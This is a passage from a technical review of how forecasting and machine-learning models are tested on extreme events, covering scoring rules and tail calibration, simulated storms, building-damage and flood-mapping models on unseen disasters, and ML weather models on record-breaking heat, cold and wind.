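*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed the same reversal with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a random part with twice the variance. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. The extremist had a larger mean squared error than the perfect forecaster over all outcomes (6.96 versus 0.67), but a smaller one on the largest 5% of outcomes (1.61 versus 2.12).

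The perfect forecaster loses because an outcome usually becomes extreme when its random part is large, and nobody can forecast that part. In this simulation, the perfect forecast is on average a third of the outcome, so on average it falls short by 1.3 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 3. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes this point about weather forecasts. As testers select more extreme events, even an ideal forecast of the average outcome will seem to underpredict by more. That pattern alone is therefore not evidence that a model fails beyond its training data.

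The public often judges forecasters in the same way. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for not warning the public, and an Italian court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

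Forecasters can also manipulate other ways of selecting extreme cases. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems, A and B, on hours with at least 20 millimetres of rain. B's operators see A's forecast before they issue their own. If the agency counts hours when either forecast reaches 20 millimetres, B's operators can raise their forecast to 20 whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecast decides which hours count, A's developers can cap it at 19.9 and avoid any further comparison.

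The choice of score also changes which weather model looks best. Biegert and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with three machine-learning models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The table shows how often the models forecast heat records, combining forecasts made 1 to 10 days ahead.

| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
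|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error on the records that occurred, because this measure does not count its many false alarms. Biegert and colleagues then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which Taggart developed to score single-number forecasts of extremes without rewarding exaggeration. HRES did considerably worse on this measure than all three machine-learning models at longer lead times.

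The weighted score is also biased, because it can penalize a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the record is 35°C, a forecast of 34°C on a day that reaches 36°C gets a penalty of 1, but a forecast of 36°C on a day that reaches 34°C gets a penalty of 3. Biegert and colleagues warn that this may not suit users for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm. They also measured how informative the forecasts were separately from how well calibrated they were. All four models were about equally informative, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind, so most of the difference in scores came from calibration.

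### CRPS and its threshold-weighted form

Forecasts that state a full probability distribution are easier to score fairly. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe. The most common proper score for quantities such as river levels is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the river peaks at or below level z, and y is the actual peak. The term 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the peak was at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible level. For a single-number forecast, the result equals the absolute error.

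Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of a 3-metre peak and a 50% chance of a 5-metre peak, and the river reaches 5.2 metres. Between 3 and 5 metres, the squared difference between the forecast and observed cumulative probabilities is 0.25, which contributes 0.5 over 2 metres. Between 5 and 5.2 metres, it is 1, which contributes 0.2. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is therefore 0.7 metres, compared with 1.2 metres for a forecast of exactly 4 metres.

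The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference by a weight, w(z), before adding it up:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

To focus on floods, the town can set the weight to 1 above 4 metres and 0 below. The forecast in the example then scores 0.45. If the river had peaked at 2.5 metres, the same forecast would have scored 0.25, because it gave a 50% chance of a flood that did not happen. Ordinary days stay in the test, so false alarms count, and the score remains proper.

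### How a good score can hide a wrong tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Let G be the true distribution and F another distribution with a heavier tail. A forecaster mixes them, giving F a small share λ and G the rest. The mixture's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by at most

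λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

S(G, F) is the expected score of forecasting G when the outcomes follow F. The bracket is fixed, so choosing a small enough λ makes the penalty arbitrarily small. But the mixture's tail is still wrong, because F's contribution dominates at high enough levels.

For example, suppose the rain in a storm averages 10 millimetres, and the chance of more than x millimetres is e^(−x/10). A forecaster gives 99% weight to this distribution and 1% to a heavier-tailed one with the same average, in which that chance is 1/(1 + x/10)². The expected CRPS is only about 0.0005% worse than for the correct forecast, even though the forecast chance of more than 150 millimetres is almost 130 times too high.

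With unlimited data, a score such as the CRPS would still rank the true distribution first, but with real data, random variation between storms would hide a difference this small. The theorem also covers weighted scores, and Allen, Koh and colleagues later showed that combining several scores does not remove this limitation. Brehmer and Strokorb also proved that no scoring function has its lowest expected value at the true value of ξ, the tail-shape parameter that extrapolated prediction ranges depend on.

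### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking extreme forecasts directly instead of relying on a score, using two comparisons at a high threshold.

To check occurrence, the tester divides the number of times the outcome exceeded the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. Suppose the forecast probabilities that the town's river would pass 4 metres add up to 12 over many years, but the river passed that level 18 times. The ratio is 1.5, so floods were 50% more common than forecast.

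To check severity, the tester looks only at the 18 floods. For each one, the tester calculates what share of the forecast distribution above 4 metres lies below the actual peak. If the forecasts are right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are above 0.8, the floods were more severe than forecast.

A forecast can pass the check on how often extremes occur and fail the check on how severe they are. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who gives the right average probability of extremes but puts the high probabilities on the wrong days. This forecaster passes the occurrence check, yet the extremes that happen are much more severe than forecast. A forecast can also pass both checks and still not be useful. A forecaster who issued the same long-run distribution of river levels every evening would pass, but the forecast would not help anyone decide whether to evacuate tonight.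 Testing the forecasts separately for wet and dry evenings would expose this problem, though it would leave even fewer floods in each group.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to rainfall forecasts one day ahead for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. ECMWF's ensemble of 51 forecasts was too narrow and tended to predict too much rain. They corrected it with two statistical models, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better, and both models looked reliable by the usual checks. But the logistic model gave too little probability to heavy rain, while the extreme value model was much more reliable in the tail.

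Some formal tests rejected the extreme value model's severity forecasts at 5 and 10 millimetres and narrowly rejected its occurrence forecasts at 15. The tests also treat every forecast as independent, although one storm can soak dozens of stations. Rainfall of 15 millimetres in a day is only about the 99.5th percentile at these stations, which is wet but far from a disaster.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to train models to be reliable in the tail. They used forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations, mostly in the UK, and counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. They trained one set of models with the CRPS alone, and others with either a penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS added to the loss.

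For a simple linear model, the direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65%, but it nearly tripled overall miscalibration from a low starting point and worsened the CRPS by 5%. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS reduced tail miscalibration by 45%, increased overall miscalibration by 14%, and left the CRPS almost unchanged. For a neural network, the threshold-weighted CRPS reduced tail miscalibration by 49% on average, while the direct penalty reduced it by only 2%.

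Wessel and colleagues also trained the same neural network 100 times with different random starting weights. All had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but some were fairly reliable for extreme winds while others were badly wrong. A team that picks the version with the best CRPS therefore leaves its reliability in extreme winds largely to chance. The threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about 45 kilometres per hour, is only a strong breeze. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher speeds but had too few observations.

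### Pooling regions and withholding known events

Testers can collect more extreme events by combining records from different places. Fifty rivers with 40-year records should have about 20 hundred-year floods between them, while one river will probably have none. To show 99% coverage on such floods, they would still need about 750 such rivers, even if every river flooded independently. Neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm, so the real number would be higher.

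Pooled coverage is an average across places, so it can be high even if the predicted ranges always miss the observed value on one river. Pooled results are evidence that a method generally works, but not that it works on a particular river.

Testers can also withhold known disasters from training. Tsao and colleagues point out that randomly splitting the data is not enough, because the training and test sets may contain similarly extreme storms. They ranked the storms in a decade of Texas rainfall by duration and peak intensity, then withheld all 96 storm windows beyond a set boundary, including Hurricane Harvey.

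Withholding the most extreme events from training tests a model on real outcomes more extreme than any it learned from. However, it adds no disasters to the record, and it removes the most informative examples from training. If engineers retrain with those examples before deployment, the deployed model is not the one they tested. Developers also know what the withheld disasters looked like, which may influence their design choices.

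### Simulated disasters

Simulation can supply disasters that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal turned Hurricane Fiona towards the US East Coast by adjusting the storm's starting conditions in 1,000 small steps. Each step lowered the forecast air pressure near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012, while a penalty discouraged large changes. The altered storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, lower than Sandy's 940. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into similar storms.

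Emergency planners could use these storms to test whether a forecasting system widens its ranges or an OOD detector raises a flag, but not to measure coverage, which is the share of naturally occurring events whose outcomes fall within the predicted ranges. Hakim and Agrawal give no probabilities for their storms. When they ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, none came close to the altered Fiona.

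The simulator's grid cells are 2.8 degrees wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. For most of the unaltered run, it simulated Fiona's pressure as 985 to 990 hectopascals, when the actual pressure was 930 to 935. It was also trained partly on ERA5, which many weather models train on too. If a forecasting system shares the simulator's errors, a test on simulated storms will not reveal them.

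Tsao and colleagues built StormGen, a generative model that produces many possible versions of a storm from its opening hours of rain. They checked what share of the most severe 2% of reference storms had a close counterpart among 6,000 generated ones. StormGen had counterparts for 45%, compared with 3% for stochastic storm transposition, the usual method of moving past storms to new locations. A catalogue of 6,000 observed storms had counterparts for 33%, but its uncertainty range overlaps with StormGen's, so StormGen performed about as well as real storms.

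The Harvey test started from one hour of rain and a setting for an extreme storm, so it was not a forecast of whether a disaster would happen. The median of 64 runs was 268 millimetres over two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data, which are short-range forecasts from a weather model and not direct measurements. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues say its storms need calibration before being used to estimate how often such rain occurs, and they count them as scenarios, not extra years of record.

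More scenarios can still improve a flood test. When Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 historical rainfall patterns to the same 24-hour total, the middle 80% of peak flows in their flood model ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres per second. They also report that adding scenarios to 12 historical storms raised the share of unseen flood responses with a close counterpart from 72% to 97%. The added scenarios were altered historical storms standing in for StormGen's output, so the experiment does not show what StormGen itself would contribute.

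A different kind of simulation does supply probabilities. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 parallel simulations of summer weather in a physics-based climate model called PlaSim. At set times, a fast machine-learning model forecast where each simulation was heading. The algorithm copied simulations that were moving towards a heatwave, stopped others, and adjusted the final probabilities to account for this selection.

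Lancelin and colleagues tested the method on week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, checking its estimates against 50,000 ordinary simulations. It accurately estimated the strength of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while a set of 400 ordinary simulations was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, direct simulation needed up to about 100 times as much computation as the method. The machine-learning model on its own gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur once a decade.

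Simulations like these could provide the hundreds of independent extreme events that a coverage test needs, along with how often each should occur. If a method's 99% ranges often missed the simulated outcomes, there would be little reason to trust them in real heatwaves. Good coverage would be weaker evidence that the ranges are reliable in real heatwaves, because it would apply only to PlaSim's climate. Lancelin and colleagues held that climate constant and did not examine how closely its rare heatwaves match real ones.

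## Damage and flood maps tested on disasters left out of training

Satellites have photographed many real disasters, so researchers who map damage and floodwater can test a model on new events without a simulator. They train the model on some disasters and test it on at least one held-out event, a disaster left entirely out of training.

### Random splits and splits by disaster

The common alternative is to pool the images from all disasters and pick the test images at random. Suppose a dataset has 500 images of one hurricane, and 100 of them end up in the test set. The 400 left for training show the same kinds of roofs from the same satellite angle, and some show streets next to those in the test images. The model then only has to recognise damage from this hurricane, which is easier than recognising damage from any disaster.

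The xBD dataset of satellite images covers 19 disasters and grades each building as undamaged, slightly damaged, heavily damaged or destroyed. Its official test set, which the xView2 competition used, contains new images of disasters that are also in the training set.

Most damage studies report F1 scores. For one category, such as "destroyed", the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of buildings that the model correctly puts in the category, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it misses. If a model finds 60 of 100 destroyed buildings and wrongly calls 20 others destroyed, its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. The xView2 score gives 30% of the weight to finding buildings and 70% to grading their damage.

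Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, showed that a random split can hide both poor performance on new disasters and large differences between networks. Their two networks scored 0.77 and 0.78 on the official test set. They then retrained both without eight of the disasters, which made up nearly half of the data. The retrained networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 on new images of disasters they had trained on, but 0.44 and 0.61 on the eight unseen disasters.

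Part of that drop came from having fewer disasters to learn from. When Benson and Ecker withheld only two or three disasters at a time, the networks scored 0.60 and 0.67 on the unseen ones. They also tried adjusting the networks. Many networks rescale their internal numbers using averages from the training images. Benson and Ecker recalculated these averages from images of the new disaster, which requires no labels, and averaged the network's weights over the last stages of training. Together, these changes raised the scores on the eight disasters to 0.59 and 0.68.

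Later studies found similar gaps. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), the model with the best score on the official split did poorly on unseen disasters, while a model with less capacity held up better, perhaps because it had memorised less about each event. In *AB2CD* (2023), Nitsche, Mukkavilli and colleagues withheld the same groups of disasters as Benson and Ecker. Their network's F1 for telling damaged buildings from undamaged ones was 0.86, compared with 0.87 on the official test set, but its F1 for heavy damage fell from 0.77 to 0.51. An October 2026 review by Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, still lists unseen events and regions among the open difficulties.

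### A Bayesian damage model on the Ahr flood

These tests measured accuracy but did not score the models' uncertainty estimates. Hertel and colleagues came closer to doing so with *BayeSiamMTL*, their partly Bayesian damage model. They trained it on xBD and tested it on nearly 10,000 buildings in the Ahr valley, which flooded in 2021. The Ahr images came from an aircraft instead of a satellite and were much sharper than those in xBD.

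The table gives weighted F1 scores, which average the categories' F1 scores in proportion to each category's size. The xBD column gives scores on new images of disasters seen in training. The researchers trained the version in the last row on the Ahr data to estimate the best achievable score.

| Version | xBD | Ahr | Ahr, "damaged" only | Ahr, "destroyed" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.2% | 37.9% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
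| Bayesian, random starting weights | 83.5% | 45.2% | 37.3% | 47.2% |
| Bayesian, pretrained and fine-tuned | 89.4% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Trained on the Ahr | | 75.3% | 81.9% | 65.0% |

The best Bayesian version closed 42% of the gap between the ordinary network and the one trained on the Ahr. Almost all of the improvement was in the "damaged" category, and the score for destroyed buildings barely changed. The model scored 36 points lower on the Ahr than on xBD, so a response team relying on the xBD score would have received a much worse map than it expected.

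Hertel and colleagues credit the Bayesian method, which averages over many plausible networks and so depends less on particular training examples. But the best version also started from the ordinary network's finished weights and then trained further on finding and grading buildings at the same time. The Bayesian version without these steps gained 7.3 points on the Ahr, compared with 15.8 for the best version. The comparison does not include an ordinary network with the same further training, which would have separated the effect of the Bayesian method from that of the extra training.

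Some evidence suggests that the further training mattered. On xBD's official test with four damage grades, the F1 for finding buildings rose from 65.4% in the ordinary network to 78.2% in the best version, even though the part that finds buildings is not Bayesian in either.

The ordinary network's score on the Ahr is uncertain. *Rapid domain adaptation for disaster impact assessment* (Hertel, Geiß and colleagues, 2025) trained an ordinary network of the same design on xBD. Its weighted F1 on the Ahr was 44.1%, according to *Fernerkundungsbasiertes KI-Verfahren für Deutschland zur automatischen Erkennung von Hochwasserschäden* (2026), slides from KI4FloodDamage, the German project behind both studies. That is 6.2 points higher than the ordinary network in the table and only 1.1 points lower than the plain Bayesian version. Differences in training can therefore change the score on an unseen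 flood by about as much as Bayesian weights did. The *BayeSiamMTL* experiments also used a single random seed.

According to the slides, labels for five Ahr buildings in each category raised the ordinary network's score to 53.6%, level with the best Bayesian version. An adaptation that used the disaster's intensity and building outlines from an outside source raised it to 71.3%. The Bayesian model needs no data from the new event, so it still has a practical advantage in the first hours, when nobody has labelled anything.

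Hertel and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as calibrated but report no calibration error or coverage for either dataset. They do plot the probabilities for all 2.35 billion pixels in their xBD test set. For most pixels of destroyed buildings, the model gave "destroyed" a high probability, but for a smaller group the probability was near zero, so the model was confidently wrong about some destroyed buildings even in disasters included in its training data.

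The calibration matters because the researchers turn the probabilities into best-case and worst-case damage maps. They ignore every category with a probability below 7.5% and map the mildest and most severe of the remaining ones. A building with a 60% chance of being undamaged, 30% of being damaged and 10% of being destroyed would appear as undamaged on the best-case map and destroyed on the worst-case map. If the model estimates a 2% chance of destruction when the true chance is 10%, the worst-case map won't show the building as destroyed. In the one Ahr scene the researchers examined this way, the worst-case map agreed best with the labels, which suggests that the model underestimated the damage there.

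### Why probabilities shift with the disaster

The mix of damage differs between disasters, and this alone can make a model miscalibrated. Suppose that heavily damaged and destroyed buildings are equally common in the training data and that a blurry roof fits both categories equally well, so the correct probability of "destroyed" is 50%. The same roof has a 90% chance of belonging to a destroyed building in a wildfire that destroys nine of every ten buildings it damages, but a 10% chance in a hurricane that destroys one in ten. A model that still gives 50% is wrong in both disasters, even if each kind of damage looks exactly as it did in training.

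The 2026 BRIGHT challenge, a competition to map damage to individual buildings, used a wildfire and a hurricane with roughly this contrast as its unseen test events. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes the winning entry, which first identified the type of disaster in each scene and then adjusted the threshold for each damage category to match. The model was also trained further on its most confident predictions for the unlabelled test images. These steps, along with combining several models, raised the entry's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and grading buildings, from 0.11 to 0.18.

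The result shows that unlabelled images of a new disaster, which response teams always have, contain useful information about its mix of damage. However, the final score is low, and it measures detection quality, not whether the adjusted probabilities were right. Training on a model's own predictions can also reinforce its mistakes.

Studies of damage models seldom evaluate the uncertainty estimates. In *An Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Decision Support System for Disaster Response*, Bin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added Monte Carlo dropout to a damage model and showed experts the resulting uncertainty maps, but their comparisons on xBD measured only accuracy and speed. The few studies that measure the quality of uncertainty estimates on unseen disasters are about mapping floodwater.

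### Calibration of flood maps on unseen floods

Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods*, used 446 hand-labelled optical satellite images of 11 floods from the public Sen1Floods11 dataset. They compared U-Net, a standard network for labelling every pixel, with Prithvi-Tiny, a small network that others had pretrained on many satellite images. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, grouping pixels by predicted probability of water.

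On new images of floods seen in training, the error was 1.4 percentage points for U-Net and 0.4 for Prithvi-Tiny. On a flood in Bolivia that neither network had seen, U-Net did better, with an error of 1.5 points against 2.5 for Prithvi-Tiny. Farajpoor and Narimani then left each of the 11 floods out of training in turn, and Prithvi-Tiny did better again, with an average error of 0.9 points against 3.0 for U-Net. Testing on a single unseen flood can therefore lead to choosing the wrong model. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly with images from the other ten floods, so the Bolivian flood is the cleanest test, but it has only 15 images.

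These calibration errors are all small compared with the 20 to 40 points that image classifiers reached under heavy corruption. A low average error is easier to get on flood maps, because about 89% of the labelled pixels are dry and most of those are obviously dry. A useless map that gave every pixel a 10.6% chance of being water, the overall share of water in the data, would have a calibration error of zero.

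On familiar floods, about 70% of the errors were within two pixels of a shoreline, an area that made up 7% of all pixels. Prithvi-Tiny mislabelled 22% of the pixels in this area, compared with 0.65% of the rest. These pixels also show whether a street at the edge of a flood is passable.

Farajpoor and Narimani tested whether uncertainty can locate such errors, using the entropy of each pixel's water probability p:

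H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the probability is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. Many of the misclassified pixels had high entropy, but others did not. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Global Flood Extent Segmentation* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports the same pattern in preliminary results from a network that predicts its own uncertainty, with higher values along shorelines and in misclassified areas. An analyst could use either signal to decide where to look first, but neither identifies water that the model confidently labels as land.

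### Limiting how much water a map misses

Conformal methods can also control a map's errors. Conformal risk control extends the idea from coverage to any error that shrinks as the prediction grows. For flood maps, the error is the share of real water that the map misses. The map marks a pixel as flooded if its probability is at least t, so lowering t misses less water but marks more dry land. To keep the average missed share at or below α, the method takes the largest t for which

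(n × R(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

R(t) is the average share of water missed across n calibration images. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the map misses all the water in the new image. With a limit of 10%, R(t) can be at most 1% for 10 calibration images, 5.5% for 20 and 8.2% for 50. With fewer than nine images, no threshold satisfies the condition.

Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, tested this on radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. They trained a network on all but one of the floods in Sen1Floods11, set the threshold with 66 to 78 other images from the same floods, and applied both to the flood they had left out. They did this for ten floods, four of which are in the table. Overlap is the area that both the map and the labels mark as water, divided by the area that at least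 one of them marks.

| Unseen flood | Threshold t | Water missed | Mapped area compared with real water | Overlap at t = 50% | Overlap at the conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 0.2% | 17% | 5.7 times | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Nigeria (4 images) | 0.2% | 20% | 4.6 times | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Mekong | 0% | 0% | 4.2 times | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0% | 0% | 21.6 times | 0.55 | 0.05 |

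The maps for Somalia and Nigeria exceeded the 10% limit. The guarantee does not cover them, because images of a new flood are not exchangeable with images of old ones. For the Mekong, the United States and the six floods that the table leaves out, the method set the threshold to zero and marked every pixel as flooded. These maps miss no flooded areas, but they are useless to a rescue team because they don't distinguish flooded areas from dry ones.

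The researchers set the thresholds before looking at images of the unseen floods, so those floods cannot explain why some thresholds were zero. The lowest threshold above zero was 1/512, or about 0.2%. Since the method rejected it, the network must have assigned a probability below 0.2% to roughly 9% or more of the water in the average calibration image, even though those images came from familiar floods. Nisfer and colleagues did not try thresholds between 0 and 1/512, which might have worked.

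They also set the threshold using labelled images from the new flood, which should be closer to exchangeable with the rest of that flood's images. With ten labelled images, the maps met the 10% limit in every trial where the method could set a threshold, but only 2 of the 210 scheduled trials produced a threshold above zero. With 20 images, 12 of 150 trials met the limit with a threshold above zero. With 50, 24 of 30 trials did so for a flood in Paraguay, but none did for India or the United States. The typical Paraguay map marked 26% of the area as water, when the true share was about 8%.

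Fifty images are a lot to label during an emergency, since each covers an area about 5 kilometres across. In *Uncertainty-Aware Flood Segmentation from Sentinel 2 Observations with Conformal Prediction*, Konidakis, Panayidou and colleagues (2025) recommend rotating images between training and calibration so that each serves both purposes. That makes better use of scarce labels but does not make a new flood exchangeable with old ones. Nisfer and colleagues tested only one network design, with one training run per flood. A network with fewer confident errors could give much more useful maps under the same rule.

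Another option is to make no prediction where the input looks unfamiliar. Li, Matgen and Chini (2026), in *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping*, measured how common an image's features were in the training data and withheld predictions where they were rare. On radar images of several real floods, including flooded towns and flooded vegetation, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.684 for a Bayesian network and 0.603 for a deep ensemble. The disagreement those two methods rely on was thus a weak sign of unfamiliar flood images.

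The maps missed 36.9% of the water before these predictions were withheld, and 28.5% of the water in the remaining areas afterward. Nisfer and colleagues add that the method's errors exceeded the chosen limit in complex scenes that did not match the calibration data.

### Labels that disagree

All these scores treat the labels as the truth, but people assigned the labels by looking at images, and the labels depend on which images they saw. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The annotators used the same damage scale and building outlines for both sets of images.

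The drone and satellite labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, a figure that uses the best-matching satellite label wherever a building appeared in several satellite images. They differed for 32% when the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight was used. Two satellite images of the same building led to different labels only 7.4% of the time, so inconsistency between satellite labels cannot explain most of the disagreement.

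Where drone images showed heavy damage, the satellite annotators chose "undamaged" or "slightly damaged" more than twice as often as "heavily damaged". The two sources agreed on the number of destroyed buildings, which are easy to recognise from above. Drone images are sharper, but their labels can still be wrong, because water inside a house may leave no trace on the roof.

A confidence score that is well calibrated against one set of labels can therefore be badly calibrated against another. Suppose a satellite model's predictions at 90% confidence match the satellite labels 90% of the time. If the satellite labels match the drone labels for 68% of buildings, and the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' disagreements, those predictions match the drone labels only 61% to 64% of the time, and better calibration on satellite labels cannot close this gap.

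The same problem may have affected the Ahr test. *BayeSiamMTL* was trained on damage labels from satellite images, while the Ahr labels came from a survey with pixels 7 centimetres wide. If annotators see more damage in sharper images, as they did after the hurricanes, even a model that reproduces satellite labels perfectly will miss some of it. This could partly explain the low score in the "damaged" category, though nobody has tested it.

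Nitsche and colleagues had worse labels for the same flood. Their network had an F1 of 0.01 for damaged buildings in the Ahr valley and 0.03 for destroyed ones. The labels came from the EU's emergency mapping service, which had no category for undamaged buildings, graded some buildings in batches, and skipped others. Training on half of the Ahr data hardly helped, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how well the network handles unseen events.

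An inspector's assessment on the ground is the standard that matters to a homeowner. Manzini and colleagues examined 11 public datasets for training damage models, and none includes such assessments, partly because privacy rules stop agencies from sharing them. They also cite a National Academies study of the aftermath of Hurricane Laura, when people graded houses in Louisiana from drone images alone. Some grades were wrong, and repairable houses were demolished.

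Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers stop pursuing small gains in agreement with image labels and build calibrated models that predict a range of damage grades containing the one an inspector would give. For a single house, the range might run from "slightly damaged" to "heavily damaged". To check how often the ranges contain the inspector's grade, researchers would need inspectors' grades from several disasters, matched to the buildings in the images.

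## Weather forecasts tested on record-breaking and withheld events

Weather forecasters have more data to test their models against than damage mappers, who seldom have ground inspections. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, air pressure and other quantities for the whole globe several times a day, on a quarter-degree grid, so researchers can check a forecast for any past date and place. Recent years contain enough record-breaking weather to test models outside their training range.

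### How a weather model learns from ERA5

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the recipe that most machine-learning weather models share. A neural network, N, turns the state of the atmosphere at one time into its state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = N_θ(x(t))

The state x is a set of global maps of quantities such as wind and humidity, θ denotes the network's weights, and the time step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. The network learns to predict the next state from a past one using about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ERA5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the reanalysis. A trained network such as ECMWF's AIFS then forecasts further ahead by using its own output as input. A physics-based model such as ECMWF's HRES instead solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those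 equations also hold on record-breaking days.

Many models are trained to minimize squared error, which affects how they forecast extremes. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If the local record is 40°C and today's weather is equally likely to lead to 34°C or 42°C in five days, that forecast is 38°C, which is below the record even though the record has an even chance of being broken.

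### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three models that each issue a single value: GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (a team in Shanghai). For each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of almost all the models. They counted any value beyond it in 2018 or 2020 as a record.

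In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Roughly one in 1,100 of the year's 179 million or so values (244,450 cells, checked twice a day) was a heat record. Records are defined by month, so a mild January day can be a heat record, and many of these records endangered nobody.

Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three machine-learning models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days.

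The result held in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and when the researchers kept only the largest record per cell and month. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which may have included a few values beyond the 2017 limits, but it still did worse than HRES.

Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring the ERA5-trained models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analyses. They also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analyses as HRES, and HRES again did best on records. But the number of records in 2020 depended heavily on which data set they used as the truth.

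| Type of record | Records according to ERA5 | Records according to ECMWF's analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

Both columns use limits from ERA5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the analyses produce more records because their finer resolution preserves sharper local extremes. Many of the additional wind records may therefore reflect the change of data source rather than unprecedented weather. Switching the reference data alone can also reverse model rankings, as *Beyond the record* found when it re-examined single-valued forecasts for 2020.

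### Errors that grow with the margin

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the records by how much each one broke the previous record. In two-day forecasts, the machine-learning models' errors grew almost linearly with that margin. Most of the error was bias, with forecasts too cool during heat records and too warm during cold ones. HRES's error hardly changed with the margin for cold records, and the model had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

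The researchers call this pattern an implicit "soft cap", a local value near the training record that forecasts rarely exceed by much. If forecasts for a town stopped at its record of 40°C, they would be 1, 3 and 5 degrees too low on days that reached 41, 43 and 45°C. The machine-learning models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as its reference data contained.

The forecaster's dilemma would produce some of this pattern even without a cap. In the earlier example, the ideal forecast of 38°C is 4 degrees too low whenever the record is broken. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that such forecasts are not directly comparable with HRES, which is a single run of a physics model and does not average over possible outcomes. HRES forecast higher temperatures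 than the average of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of the 2022 heat records.

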